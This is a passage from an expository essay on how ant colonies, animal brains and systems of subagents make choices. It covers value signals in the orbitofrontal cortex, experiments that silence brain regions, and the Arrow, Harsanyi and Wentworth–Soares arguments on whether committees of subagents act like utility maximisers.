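Experience seems to change these weights. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which 54 colonies first chose between nests with small entrances and nests with dark interiors. The experimenters then gave 26 colonies choices between nests that differed only in entrance size, and 28 colonies choices between nests that differed only in light level. Afterwards, the colonies relied more on the feature that had been useful to them. A utility function fitted to the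 colonies' choices before this training would wrongly predict some of their choices after it.

Recruitment can also make a colony's choice depend on more than F(q). Whether an ant follows a nestmate to a site depends partly on how many others have already accepted that site. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) models groups in which commitment to an option attracts further commitment. For example, if an option's attraction is its quality multiplied by the square of the number already committed to it, a better option with a quality of 1.1 and one supporter has an attraction of 1.1, while a worse option with a quality of 1 and four supporters has an attraction of 16. If individuals choose in proportion to attraction, the next one will choose the better option only about 6% of the time.

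In the model, strong feedback gives the group several stable outcomes, and its starting point determines which one it reaches. The feedback needed for this increases with the number of options, because early commitment is divided among more of them. With three options, the best might attract 96% of the group or only 36%, with 32% at each of the other two, depending on the conditions. An extra option can therefore change the group's preference between the others even though no individual compares them.

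Feedback offers another explanation for the slime mould's response to a third food. Its tubes grow as more fluid flows through them, which Nicolis and colleagues describe as very strong feedback. They think feedback is weak in *Temnothorax* ants, because an ant leads only one nestmate at a time until the colony reaches a quorum. That could explain why ant colonies resist decoys and slime moulds do not. On this account, the slime mould's inconsistency isn't evidence for Latty and Beekman's suggestion that it compares the values of foods.

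Even without recruitment, a colony may commit too early. In a large colony with the same mix of thresholds as our ten ants, 30% of ants would accept a nest of quality 3.5 and 60% would accept one of quality 6.5. If ants find both nests equally often, a colony that moves as soon as one ant accepts a nest will choose the worse one a third of the time. If it waits until four ants have accepted the same nest, this falls to about 17%.

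A larger quorum does not help if the worse nest is much easier to find. If ants find it first three times as often, but accept it with probability 0.3 rather than 0.6, early acceptances favour it by 3 × 0.3 to 0.6, or 3 to 2. Waiting until one nest has four acceptances then raises the chance of the worse choice from 60% to about 71%. The colony does better if it gives ants that reject the worse nest enough time to find the better one. Once all ten ants in our original example have finished searching, the better nest has 3.75 ants on average and the worse one has 2.25.

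Real colonies seem to allow enough time. In experiments that Robinson and colleagues used to check their model, a good nest was 120 cm from the old one and a poor nest was 30 cm away, and colonies were able to choose the good one. Most ants that found the good nest first stayed with it, whereas many that found the poor nest first moved on. The number of ants at each site therefore tracked its quality well enough to overcome the poor nest's head start, and the colony moved to a site because the number there had reached a quorum. That number is a reasonable candidate for a value signal, although no ant holds it or has to compare the two sites' numbers. The external objective is less certain, since "good" in these experiments means only that colonies usually prefer such nests, and the choices alone do not show that dark nests help a colony survive.

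## Does the brain contain a decider or a common scale of value?

An ant colony can settle on a nest without any ant comparing all the candidates. An animal might need something more centralised, because its needs compete for one body. It cannot eat and drink at once, or run towards food and away from a predator when both are in the same direction. People often argue that the animal must therefore convert hunger, thirst and fear into a common currency, a single scale on which it can compare them. It is then natural to suppose that some part of the brain uses this scale to decide what to do.

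### One body, one action at a time

The physiologist Charles Sherrington called the nerve cells that drive a muscle the final common path, because every reflex that uses the muscle has to act through them. In *The behavioural final common path* (1975), the biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly applied this idea to the whole animal. They assumed that an animal's behaviour divides into activities that never occur together, and that causal factors such as dehydration determine which one occurs. Each activity is then a candidate with a certain strength that competes with the others for control of the body.

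Suppose an animal eats whenever its hunger is more than twice its thirst, and otherwise drinks. One unit of thirst then counts as much as two units of hunger, so the animal can at least be described as if it weighed both needs in a common currency. But an animal could also do one thing at a time without any rate of exchange. Herbert Simon's animal, for example, refills its food or its water depending on which alarm went off first, without comparing how urgent the two needs are.

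*Affording Affordances* (Spurrett 2018) gives a real example of a simple rule. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but they do not eat their own eggs while laying them, because their bodies release a hormone that stops the mouth from moving. Nothing in the slug represents its own eggs as a bad meal. The drawback is that a slug laying its eggs beside a good meal cannot eat that either.

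Rats can compare different kinds of reward. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover gave rats a choice between sugar solution and electrical pulses to the brain, which rats find rewarding. The researchers varied the number of pulses and the amount of sugar, and sometimes one lever delivered both. The rats' choices depended on what they would give up at the other lever, so they could weigh a longer train of pulses against a larger drink. Shizgal and Conover concluded that the utility of everything competing for an animal's behaviour "must be represented on a single, common dimension".

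"Must" may be too strong, and the common dimension could be very simple. The light-seeking machine described earlier trades one light against another because each light pulls on its steering. If sugar and brain stimulation pulled on a rat's movements in a similar way, the strength of the pull would be the common dimension, and no part of the rat would have to examine both options. Fine trade-offs are good evidence that different rewards are put on one scale somewhere between the senses and the muscles, but they do not show where this happens, or that anything reads the scale.

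### Preferences without a person

Spurrett makes a weaker claim than Shizgal and Conover. In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), he argues that preferences are a good way to select actions efficiently, and leaves open whether there are others. By a preference he means a value signal, an internal state that represents the expected value of an outcome or action. An animal that merely behaves as if it were maximising something does not have preferences in this sense.

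His argument starts from the many kinds of gains and losses an action can bring. A trip to a waterhole takes energy and time and risks meeting a predator, but it provides water and perhaps a mate. How much each of these matters depends on the animal's condition, which its sensors measure imperfectly. Artificial sweeteners, for example, set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Even a single need can require several signals. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, the cheeks and chin have four, and the lips have almost no cold receptors, so the body has to combine uneven readings before it can register that it is cold. An animal that represented the expected value of each action could use all this information in one choice.

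Spurrett describes preferences as subpersonal, meaning that they are parts of a mechanism and need not be conscious or feature in anybody's reasons. He recommends thinking of rats and insects rather than people. Preferences can also be incomplete. A creature might have finely graded preferences among foods but switch between foraging and its other activities in some other way. Efficiency alone would favour preferences that cover everything and never conflict, but Spurrett thinks no organism has them, partly because producing and processing representations of value takes resources.

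If he is right, an animal can have value signals that no inner person consults, and its scale of value may cover only some of its behaviour. But his argument is about what natural selection would favour in suitable conditions, so researchers need recordings to find out whether a particular brain contains such signals.

### Neurons that track value

Most of the search has focused on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that neurons there encode the value of juices that monkeys choose between. In such experiments, researchers vary the amounts of two juices to find where the monkey is indifferent. If it chooses one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three of apple to the monkey.

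*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes three groups of neurons found in these experiments. Offer value cells track the value of one of the juices on offer. Chosen juice cells reflect which juice the monkey picks, and chosen value cells track the value of that juice, whichever it is. The chosen value cells look most like a common currency. In our example, such a cell should respond equally to one drop of grape and three drops of apple, although they differ in taste and volume.

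However, the same firing rate in an offer value cell can stand for different values. The rate rises linearly with the value on offer, but the slope depends on the range of values available. Suppose the cells fire at up to 20 spikes per second, and offers go up to 2 drops of grape juice or 6 drops of apple juice. A grape cell then adds 10 spikes per second for each drop and an apple cell adds about 3.3, so one drop of grape and three of apple both produce 10. If grape offers now go up to 4 drops, the grape cell adds only 5 spikes per second for each drop. A circuit that compared raw firing rates would then treat two drops of grape, instead of one, as equal to three of apple.

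The monkeys' preferences did not shift in this way when the experimenters changed the range. The study concludes that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation. The circuit as a whole may therefore have a common scale, even though an observer could not read a value from one cell without knowing the context.

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that these signals are values. They define value as the worth of one item on a common scale, regardless of what else is on offer. In an early study of this region, neurons responded weakly to option B when it was offered with a better option A, but strongly when it was offered with a worse option C. Range adaptation could explain this, but Hayden and Niv think it more likely that the neurons encode a preference between the options. If so, the brain has already compared the options and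 cannot have used this signal to do it.

Most orbitofrontal neurons show no relationship to value, while some fire more as value rises and others fire less. The neurons might also encode which item is on offer. With only three items, some neurons that encode identity would by chance fire most for the best item and least for the worst.

Hayden and Niv propose a test that could distinguish between these explanations. In one experiment, researchers could tell from a monkey's orbitofrontal activity whether an offer was worth 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml of juice. If the activity represents value, two pictures that each promise 0.05 ml, shown together for the first time, should produce the same pattern as one picture that promises 0.10 ml. There would be no reason to expect this if the activity represents the identity of each picture. Hayden and Niv did not know of anyone who had run the test.

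They also raise a problem that no recording could solve. Experimenters infer value from preference, so they can't tell a value neuron from a preference neuron unless value and preference differ, and if the two do differ, it is unclear how to measure value. This is a serious difficulty for a theory that treats value as something beyond what the animal prefers. A value signal in the sense used here only has to track how good the options are for the animal and cause the choice between them, so the more pressing question is whether a signal that tracks value also causes the choice.

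### Switching regions off

A brain region can carry information about value without influencing choices. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* argues that the orbitofrontal signals do influence them, but the results from rodents conflict. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues had already switched off the outer part of this region in rats when they switched off the inner part in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018). Neither intervention changed how the rats chose between goods. The method worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task.

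On the other hand, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that silencing the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex in mice made the relative value of two juices change erratically and made choices more variable. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* also reports that rats chose worse after inhibition of the orbitofrontal cortex or the dorsomedial striatum, a deeper structure. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals can manage without the orbitofrontal cortex when they have already experienced the values directly. Some of the disagreement could therefore arise because the tasks may differ in how much the animal has to work out on the spot.

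A signal for value can also look like a signal for movement, because an animal that values the option on the left prepares to move left. Gauld, Bao and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Cortical mechanism for value-to-action transformation during economic choice*. A mouse with its head held still chose between a small certain reward, the "surebet", and a lottery that gave a reward 70% of the time. A one-second sound signalled the size of the lottery's reward. A one-second puff of air on one side then showed where the lottery was, and the mouse licked left or right to choose. The mouse could therefore form a preference during the sound, before it could plan a movement.

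In the team's illustration, the surebet pays 3 and the lottery pays 10 or nothing, with an expected value of 7. Of the 26 mice, some sought risk, some avoided it and some were neutral. Gauld and colleagues also distinguished periods when the mice were engaged in the task from periods when they were not, so a single utility function fitted to a whole session would mix two ways of behaving.

Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *From value to movement* (2025) reports that signals related to the choice and the movement appeared across the whole upper surface of the cortex. The team then used light to silence 17 of its regions in turn. During the sound, the largest and most consistent effects came from silencing the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), which earlier research had linked mainly to planning movements. Some ALM neurons encoded the choice between lottery and surebet, some encoded the side,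 and a few combined the two.

Ann Duan, who leads the group, called this the first report of any rodent brain region that is causal for abstract economic decisions independently of sensing and movement. That qualification is needed because silencing a region in Kuwabara's mice had already disrupted their choices, although its neurons encoded values by location. *The rat frontal orienting field dynamically encodes value for economic decisions* (Bao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) also reported that silencing another frontal region reduced rats' lottery choices. The orbitofrontal cortex is on the underside of the frontal lobe, so the survey of the upper surface did not compare it with ALM.

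Bao and colleagues described the effect on their rats as a change in the curve U = V^ρ, where V is the size of a reward and U its utility. For example, in a choice between a sure 3 and a 70% chance of 10, a ρ of 0.5 gives the sure reward a utility of 1.73 and the lottery an expected utility of 0.7 × 3.16 = 2.21, so the lottery is better. A ρ of 0.2 gives 1.25 and 1.11, so the sure reward is better. The curve summarises how the silenced rats chose, and a change in it does not imply that the region stores a utility function.

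These experiments are good evidence that some frontal regions carry signals that help cause economic choices. They are weaker evidence for a common scale of value. The mice and rats that chose between lotteries and sure bets were weighing amounts and probabilities of one kind of reward, so their brains did not have to put food, water and safety on the same scale.

### Choosing without values

Ivo Vlaev and colleagues arranged theories of choice along a spectrum in *Does the brain calculate value?* (2011). At one end, the brain computes a value for each option and favours the highest. At the other, choice depends directly on comparisons between options, and the brain may never compute a value for any of them.

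For example, someone looking for a flat could compare flats on rent, size and location and take the one that is best on most of these. Hayden and Niv mention laboratory studies in which people who can choose what to look at tend to view one attribute across all the options before moving to the next. We would expect someone who was calculating the value of each option to finish with one option before starting another.

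This method can show up in behaviour. Suppose flat A is the cheapest, followed by B and then C. B is the largest, followed by C and then A. C has the best location, followed by A and then B. A then beats B on rent and location, B beats C on rent and size, and C beats A on size and location. Each comparison has a clear winner, but no utility function fits all three choices. When the attributes rank the options more similarly, the same method produces a consistent order, and an observer can't tell from the choices alone that it involved no values.

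An animal can also learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. Hayden and Niv describe a learning method called actor-critic, in which the critic estimates how much reward to expect from a situation as a whole. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than this estimate, and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for these actions, so it always takes the third. These strengths do not reflect that the second action gives more juice than the first, or that the fourth gives as much as the third.

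The critic has a signal that tracks the expected reward of situations, but it does not compare the available actions. A neuroscientist who recorded this signal might easily mistake it for one that drives choice. The system uses value for learning, while the actor selects actions.

Some human behaviour fits this account. In one experiment that Hayden and Niv cite, people learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward and, separately, which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. When they later chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, although it could bring only losses and the other only gains. This makes sense if they had learned to choose that option and avoid the other. But a scale of value that resets in each context could have the same effect, so the result is stronger evidence against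 a fixed common scale than against values of every kind.

Hayden and Niv allow that the brain can compute values when it needs to, but they claim that it usually doesn't. This is hard to reject on present evidence, because most of the experiments that found value signals used tasks in which the animal only had to compare two amounts.

### Surprise instead of utility

Karl Friston's free energy principle offers a different replacement for utility: the brain works to reduce error and uncertainty in its predictions, either by revising them or by acting to make them come true. The surprise of being in a state s is −log p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the brain's model gives to that state. Friston proposed in 2010 that states are valuable to the extent that they are unsurprising, and that a goal is a state in which the animal expects to spend much of its time. An animal that expects to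 be warm nine times out of ten has a surprise of 0.11 when it is warm and 2.30 when it is cold, so it moves towards warmth. Its expectations serve as targets, as reference values do in perceptual control theory.

Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023), in *The utilitarian brain*, object that people often want what they do not expect. Revolutionaries have died for causes they knew to be hopeless, and a student who expects to fail an exam may still study for it. Similarly, most samples in routine cancer tests are healthy, but a good test errs towards false alarms because a missed cancer can kill. If a missed cancer is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, a follow-up is worthwhile once the chance of cancer exceeds about 0.1%, even though a patient at that threshold is almost certainly well.

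A defender could say that evolution has made people "expect" to be healthy or to pass exams, whatever they consciously predict. The mathematics makes this easy to arrange. For any utility function u over a finite set of states, let

p(s) = exp(u(s)) / Σ exp(u(s′)), where the sum is over all states s′.

Then −log p(s) equals −u(s) plus a constant, so an action has the lowest expected surprise exactly when it has the highest expected utility. But p no longer describes what the animal thinks will happen. An animal that has been cold for weeks and foresees another cold night would still have a p of 0.9 for warmth. Hemmatian and colleagues argue that stretching the word "expectation" this far makes the theory almost untestable. It also reintroduces utility under another name. They do not extend their criticism to later versions of the theory that openly add preferences as a separate ingredient.

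### The person inside the brain

A brain with value signals may still seem to need something that uses them to make decisions. Thomas James (2025), in *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions*, criticises the usual picture, in which the senses pass information to a separate decision stage that then sends commands to the muscles. Researchers often describe this stage as a central controller, and James thinks this amounts to putting a "little man" inside the head.

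*We do not have a decider in our brain*, an Indiana University article about his work, describes the resulting regress. If a person decides because an inner person decides, that inner person must contain another, and so on without end. Dennett had made the same objection to what he called the Cartesian Theatre.

The regress argument defeats any explanation that gives the inner decider the same abilities as the whole person, but not one that relies on something simpler. A pair of scales tips towards the heavier pan without anyone inside to judge the weights, and a circuit could similarly pass on the stronger of two signals. The brain might have one such circuit for all its choices or many, and the regress argument gives no reason to favour either possibility.

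James's positive case relies on a robot with a few simple modules that connect sensing to movement. It appears to follow walls on purpose, although nobody built a goal or a decision process into it. Two rules could be enough: veer right when nothing is near, and veer left when something is. In a room, a robot with these rules would end up following a wall on its right. In an empty field it would drive in circles, so the wall-following depends on the room as well as the robot.

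James suggests that human behaviour may have a similar explanation, which he considers simpler than one with a central controller. The robot shows that behaviour can look purposeful without a decider. However, it has only two categories, near and far, and never gives up some of one good for more of another. Shizgal and Conover's rats made such trades, so an explanation that is adequate for the robot may be incomplete for the rats.

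He also claims that decisions never cause actions. He thinks neural mechanisms cause both the action and the experience of deciding, and that a decision is an abstraction like an object's centre of mass, which nobody can move except by moving the object. The ALM experiment limits what this claim can mean, because silencing ALM during the sound changed the mouse's choice before the mouse knew which way it would have to lick. The preference therefore already existed in some physical form. James could agree that this neural state causes the action and still refuse to call it a decision, but then the disagreement is mostly about the word "decision".

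His criticism of experimental design is stronger. If an animal has to wait for a signal and then respond, the task imposes a sequence of sensing, deciding and acting. Outside the laboratory these overlap. A diner reading a menu makes dozens of eye movements, each a selection among places to look, and pointing to a dish requires constant adjustments of posture, even though the diner seems to read, decide and then move. The mouse experiment shows that a brain can form a preference before it plans a movement, but not how often brains do this when an experiment doesn't separate the two.

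Neuroscientists who still study decisions as brain processes have also moved away from a central decider. Chandrasekaran, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *No Central Executive?*, review research on perceptual decisions, such as judging what a faint stimulus is. Older studies described a chain of brain areas, each passing its results to the next. More recent ones suggest that decisions emerge from many areas that influence each other in both directions, an arrangement the review calls a "heterarchy". Choices between goods might work differently from perceptual decisions.

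Neuroscience News' *New Brain Map Shows How Decisions Emerge Across the Brain* describes the largest set of recordings so far, covering more than 600,000 neurons in 279 regions of 139 mice. It supports the view that activity related to decisions is widespread, but this does not imply that every active region influences the decision. In the experiment by Gauld and colleagues, choice signals appeared across the upper cortex, but silencing one region had the largest and most consistent effect.

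### A scale without a decider

*A Tractable Theory of Choice Based on Cell Behavior* (Valdés-Edwards and Valdes-Prieto, 2013) gives a mathematical model of how a brain could have a common scale without a decider. Some cells recall the outcomes of possible actions, and others respond to each memory with a degree of pleasure or pain. Each action also has a cell that can trigger it, which is held back by a store of inhibitory substance. Each pulse of pleasure drains some of the substance, and the first cell to run out triggers its action. All the action cells share one output channel, so when one fires, the others' stores refill.

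Suppose each store holds 100 units and each action's memories arrive at 10 pulses per second. A quarter of the memories of action A are worth 8 and the rest are worth 4, an average of 5. Half of the memories of action B are worth 6 and half are worth 2, an average of 4. A's store drains at 50 units per second and is empty after 2 seconds, while B's would take 2.5 seconds. The animal does A, which also has the higher expected utility, although no cell has compared the two actions.

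If B's memories arrived at 15 pulses per second, its store would drain at 60 units per second and B would win. Valdés-Edwards and Valdes-Prieto prove that their cells match expected utility theory exactly when three conditions hold. The information must stay the same during the choice and travel at the same speed for every option, the cells must evaluate all outcomes by one consistent criterion, and the evaluation must depend only on expected outcomes. The second condition requires a common scale, but none of the three requires a cell that oversees the others. Because the model is deliberately simplified, it shows that such a brain is possible, not that real brains work this way.

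Like McFarland and Sibly's final common path, the shared channel ensures that only one action happens at a time. It would do so even if each action's memories used a different scale. If the cells for B doubled the value of every pleasure, B would drain 80 units per second and win, but the animal would still do only one thing at a time.

A value signal and a single decider can therefore occur separately, and the table gives an example of each combination.

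| | One part selects the action | No single part selects the action |
|---|---|---|
| Value signal | A chess program that scores every legal move and plays the highest | The racing cells |
| No value signal | The robot that shoots at blue | The wall-following robot |

The best clue about where the mouse belongs in this table comes from silencing ALM in one half of the brain at a time. Doing this during the sound made the mice choose less well but did not bias them towards either side. Doing it during movement planning strongly biased them towards the side that the intact half controls. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's report, the early preference may be spread across both halves. The team's computer model predicted that neurons for the preference cooperate across the two halves while neurons for left and right compete, and simultaneous recordings from both halves matched this.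 Neither half of ALM appears to be the mouse's decider, although the two together could still act as a single circuit.

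## What happens when the parts of a system rank options differently?

The ants in a colony can produce one ranking of nests because they agree about which nests are better, and the two halves of ALM seem to cooperate over which reward the mouse prefers. Other systems have parts that work against each other, such as the heater and the air conditioner in one house, or the maternal and paternal genes in one infant. We can call a part a subagent if it has its own ranking or behaves as though it had one. A subagent can be as simple as a thermostat.

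Whether the whole system has a utility function depends both on its subagents' rankings and on the rule that turns those rankings into its choices.

### Three rules for the same parts

Suppose a machine has three parts that rank three options as follows.

| Part | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Under majority rule, the machine takes whichever of two options more parts rank higher. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two parts to one, as the three flats did when compared on rent, size and location. No utility function over A, B and C fits this cycle, although one fits each part's own ranking.

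The machine is also vulnerable to a money pump. If it starts with A, a majority favours paying a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. Each part supports two of the three swaps, but the machine ends up with A again and three pennies less. If all three parts had a use for the money, each is now worse off.

Voting cycles occur only when the parts disagree in a particular way. With three parts and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, so random rankings would produce one about 6% of the time. A cycle in this case requires each option to be some part's last choice. Three thermostats with targets of 17, 20 and 24 degrees could vote on those temperatures without a cycle, because 20 is not the furthest option from any thermostat's target.

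Under a different rule, the machine adds up the parts' utilities using fixed weights. Suppose each part gives 2 to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third, and the weights are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. A scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.05, B scores 1.10 and C scores 0.85. The machine ranks B above A above C, an order that none of its parts holds. A weighted sum always produces a utility function, because it gives each option one number.

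But the result depends on the parts' scales. If part 3's utilities were 4, 2 and 0, it would still make the same choices on its own, but the totals would become 1.30 for A, 1.10 for B and 1.35 for C, so B would fall from first place to last. Something therefore has to determine how much a unit of utility in one part counts against a unit in another. An engineer might set this, or it might depend on how strongly each part pulls on muscles they share.

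The last rule is unanimity, under which the machine makes a swap only if no part ends up worse off and at least one ends up better off. Every swap between A, B and C makes some part worse off, so the machine keeps whichever it has. With only these three options, an observer could give them all the same utility. That no longer works if we add A+, which is A with a small extra that every part likes, but not enough to change how any part ranks it against B or C. The machine will swap A for A+, so A+ must have more utility than A. But it won't swap B for either of them, or either of them for B. These refusals can't all be ties, because A and A+ would then both have the same utility as B, so the machine's preferences are incomplete.

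| Rule | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | A | B | C | None, because the choices form a cycle |
| Weighted sum | B | B | A | 1.05 for A, 1.10 for B, 0.85 for C |
| Unanimity | Whichever it has | Whichever it has | Whichever it has | None once A+ is available |

A single chooser with a just-noticeable difference could treat A, B and A+ as the machine does, but a fourth option, B+, lets us tell the two apart. The axioms for semiorders, which describe such a chooser, require that if A+ beats A and B+ beats B, then either A+ beats B or B+ beats A. The machine breaks this rule because part 2 vetoes swapping B for A+ and part 1 vetoes swapping A for B+, so a just-noticeable difference alone can't explain its refusals.

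### What Arrow and Harsanyi proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that these difficulties are not peculiar to majority voting. If there are at least three options, no rule for turning the parts' rankings into a ranking for the whole can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a complete and transitive ranking for every possible combination of the parts' rankings.
- If every part ranks X above Y, so does the whole.
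- How the whole ranks X and Y depends only on how the parts rank those two options.
- No part is a dictator, whose strict preferences the whole always follows.

Majority voting fails the first condition because it can produce cycles, and unanimity fails it because it leaves some pairs of options unranked. The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum if its numbers measure how strongly each part prefers one option to another, which is more information than a ranking contains. If the numbers are only places in a ranking, the sum violates the third condition, since moving C up or down one part's list can change the scores of A and B.

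Arrow's first condition requires a method of combining rankings to work for every possible combination. His theorem therefore doesn't rule out a consistent overall ranking for systems, such as the ant colony, whose parts never disagree in ways that would make the combined ranking inconsistent.

John Harsanyi, another economist, proved in 1955 what a whole's utility function must look like if it has one. Suppose that each part's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the whole's preferences do too, and that they all use the same probabilities. Suppose also that whenever every part is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the whole. The whole's utility function must then be

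W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + a constant,

where u₁ to uₙ are the parts' utility functions and w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights. If the whole also shares every preference that all its parts share, none of the weights needs to be negative.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the whole system satisfies the axioms, so it gives no reason to think that a particular collection of parts does. It also doesn't determine the weights on the parts' utilities.

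AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that a weighted sum is too inflexible for parts that want to share. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the number of cakes they get. If Alice has the larger weight, she gets every cake. If their weights are equal, the whole system is indifferent between all ways of dividing the cakes. It can't prefer tossing a coin for them, because the toss can't have a higher expected utility than both of its possible outcomes. The problem is smaller if each extra cake adds less utility than the last. If each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get and the weights are equal, giving them five cakes each produces a total of 4.47, while giving all ten to one person produces 3.16.

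A commenter replied that even the original Alice and Bob could do well by agreeing to give each cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, since each would then expect more cakes. Ngo answered that this would reward them for exaggerating their costs, and that whoever got no cakes would have a reason to break the agreement.

### A committee that nobody can exploit

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a committee with vetoes is often a better model of an efficient system than a single utility function. He imagined a chooser that prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and prefers a pizza with both toppings to either alone. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

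A committee of two would behave this way if one member cared only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. Their utilities are (0, 0) for cheese, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for both. If the committee starts with a cheese pizza and is offered pepperoni and then mushroom, it ends up with pepperoni. If the offers come in the opposite order, it ends up with mushroom, so its final choice depends on the order of the offers.

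Nobody can run a money pump on this committee. Every swap it accepts raises at least one member's utility and lowers nobody's, so the sum of their utilities rises with each swap, and no series of swaps can return to where it started. But the sum is not a utility function for the committee's choices. A pizza with double pepperoni, worth (2, 0), has a higher sum than a mushroom pizza, and the second member would still veto swapping the mushroom pizza for it.

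Wentworth pointed out that any preferences over finitely many options fit some committee of this kind if they contain no cycles. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had proved a similar result for lotteries. If preferences satisfy essentially all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except completeness, there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery ranks at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

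This makes the committee another as-if attribution. A system might leave options uncompared because it lacks information or can't do the calculation, and it would then behave like a committee without containing one. One reader worried that the result applied too broadly, since people who say a mind has subagents usually mean more than that its preferences have gaps. Wentworth replied that avoiding cycles is a demanding condition, and conjectured that a system could more easily evolve to meet it with real subagents than without them.

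His main real example was a financial market. Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* gives a version with two traders, Alice and Bob, who own peppers and mushrooms. With p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice's utility is log p + ½ log m and Bob's is ½ log p + log m. To simplify the numbers, suppose the market holds 12 of each, nearly all of which belong to one trader, and an outsider offers one pepper for one mushroom. If Alice owns nearly everything, she accepts, because log 13 + ½ log 11 is greater than 1½ log 12. If Bob does, he refuses, because ½ log 13 + log 11 is smaller than 1½ log 12.

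The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, so no utility function over those totals explains both responses. The responses depend on who owns what, which depends on earlier trades. Yet nobody can drain the market's wealth through a cycle of trades, because each member accepts only trades that benefit them.

We could redescribe the options as allocations, so that "Alice gets a pepper" differs from "Bob gets a pepper". Soares recommended this, and it is the same kind of move as Broome's. It accounts for the dependence on wealth, but the ranking still has gaps because Alice vetoes any allocation that is worse for her, and Bob does the same.

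### Would the parts make a deal?

A committee can avoid money pumps and still miss good opportunities. Suppose somebody offers Alice and Bob two trades. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although the two trades together would leave them with 2 more peppers and just as many mushrooms. Soares argued that capable traders would accept both, after which Alice would give Bob a pepper. If they couldn't make side payments, they might still agree to a deal before knowing which of them it would favor. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Alice will gain $1,000,000 and Bob lose $1, or the reverse. By promising to accept either result, each gains about $500,000 on average.

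Soares persuaded Wentworth to withdraw his earlier claim, which he did in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). The new argument is that the committee is safe from money pumps but still has a reason to change, because its members can do better by contracting away some of their vetoes. In the example, two people have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
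|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on half of evenings they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With their vetoes, David averages 2 and John 1.5. If both give up these vetoes, they have anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, so David averages 2.5 and John 2.

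If the offers of pepperoni came on 80% of evenings, this deal would lower David's average from 2.6 to 2.2. *Why Not Subagents?* solves this by randomising. John gives up his veto for certain, and a lottery held when they sign the contract gives David a one in four chance of having to give up his. Anchovy is then as common as before on average, while pepperoni replaces mushroom. Before the lottery, David can expect an average of 2.8 instead of 2.6, and John 1.4 instead of 1.2.

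Once they know the result, however, one of them will always regret signing. If David loses his veto, he averages 2.2. If he keeps it, they have anchovy every evening and John averages 1. The contract therefore works only if something enforces it.

*Why Not Subagents?* generalises from cases where B ranks above A and some option C is unranked against both, just as B was unranked against A and A+ in our machine. It argues that a suitable lottery can always shift some probability from A to B without changing how often C occurs. If no such trio exists, an observer can treat the remaining gaps as ties and write down a utility function. The paper concludes that committees have an incentive to turn themselves into utility maximisers.

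The argument is informal and depends on several assumptions, some of which the essay lists as potential problems. It assumes that the members have similar beliefs about which offers will come, and that they ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. Contracts may also not be worth making, or may fail because members hide what they want. A theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that a buyer and a seller who don't know each other's valuations can't always reach an efficient deal.

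Many subagents can't make agreements with each other. In the dialogue, Wentworth remarks that no argument will persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy, and Soares agrees that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. A heater and an air conditioner that work against each other can't negotiate either, but their owner can change the settings. *Why Not Subagents?* allows for this kind of outside change, since a designer or evolution could complete a system's preferences for it.

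### Are there coherence theorems?

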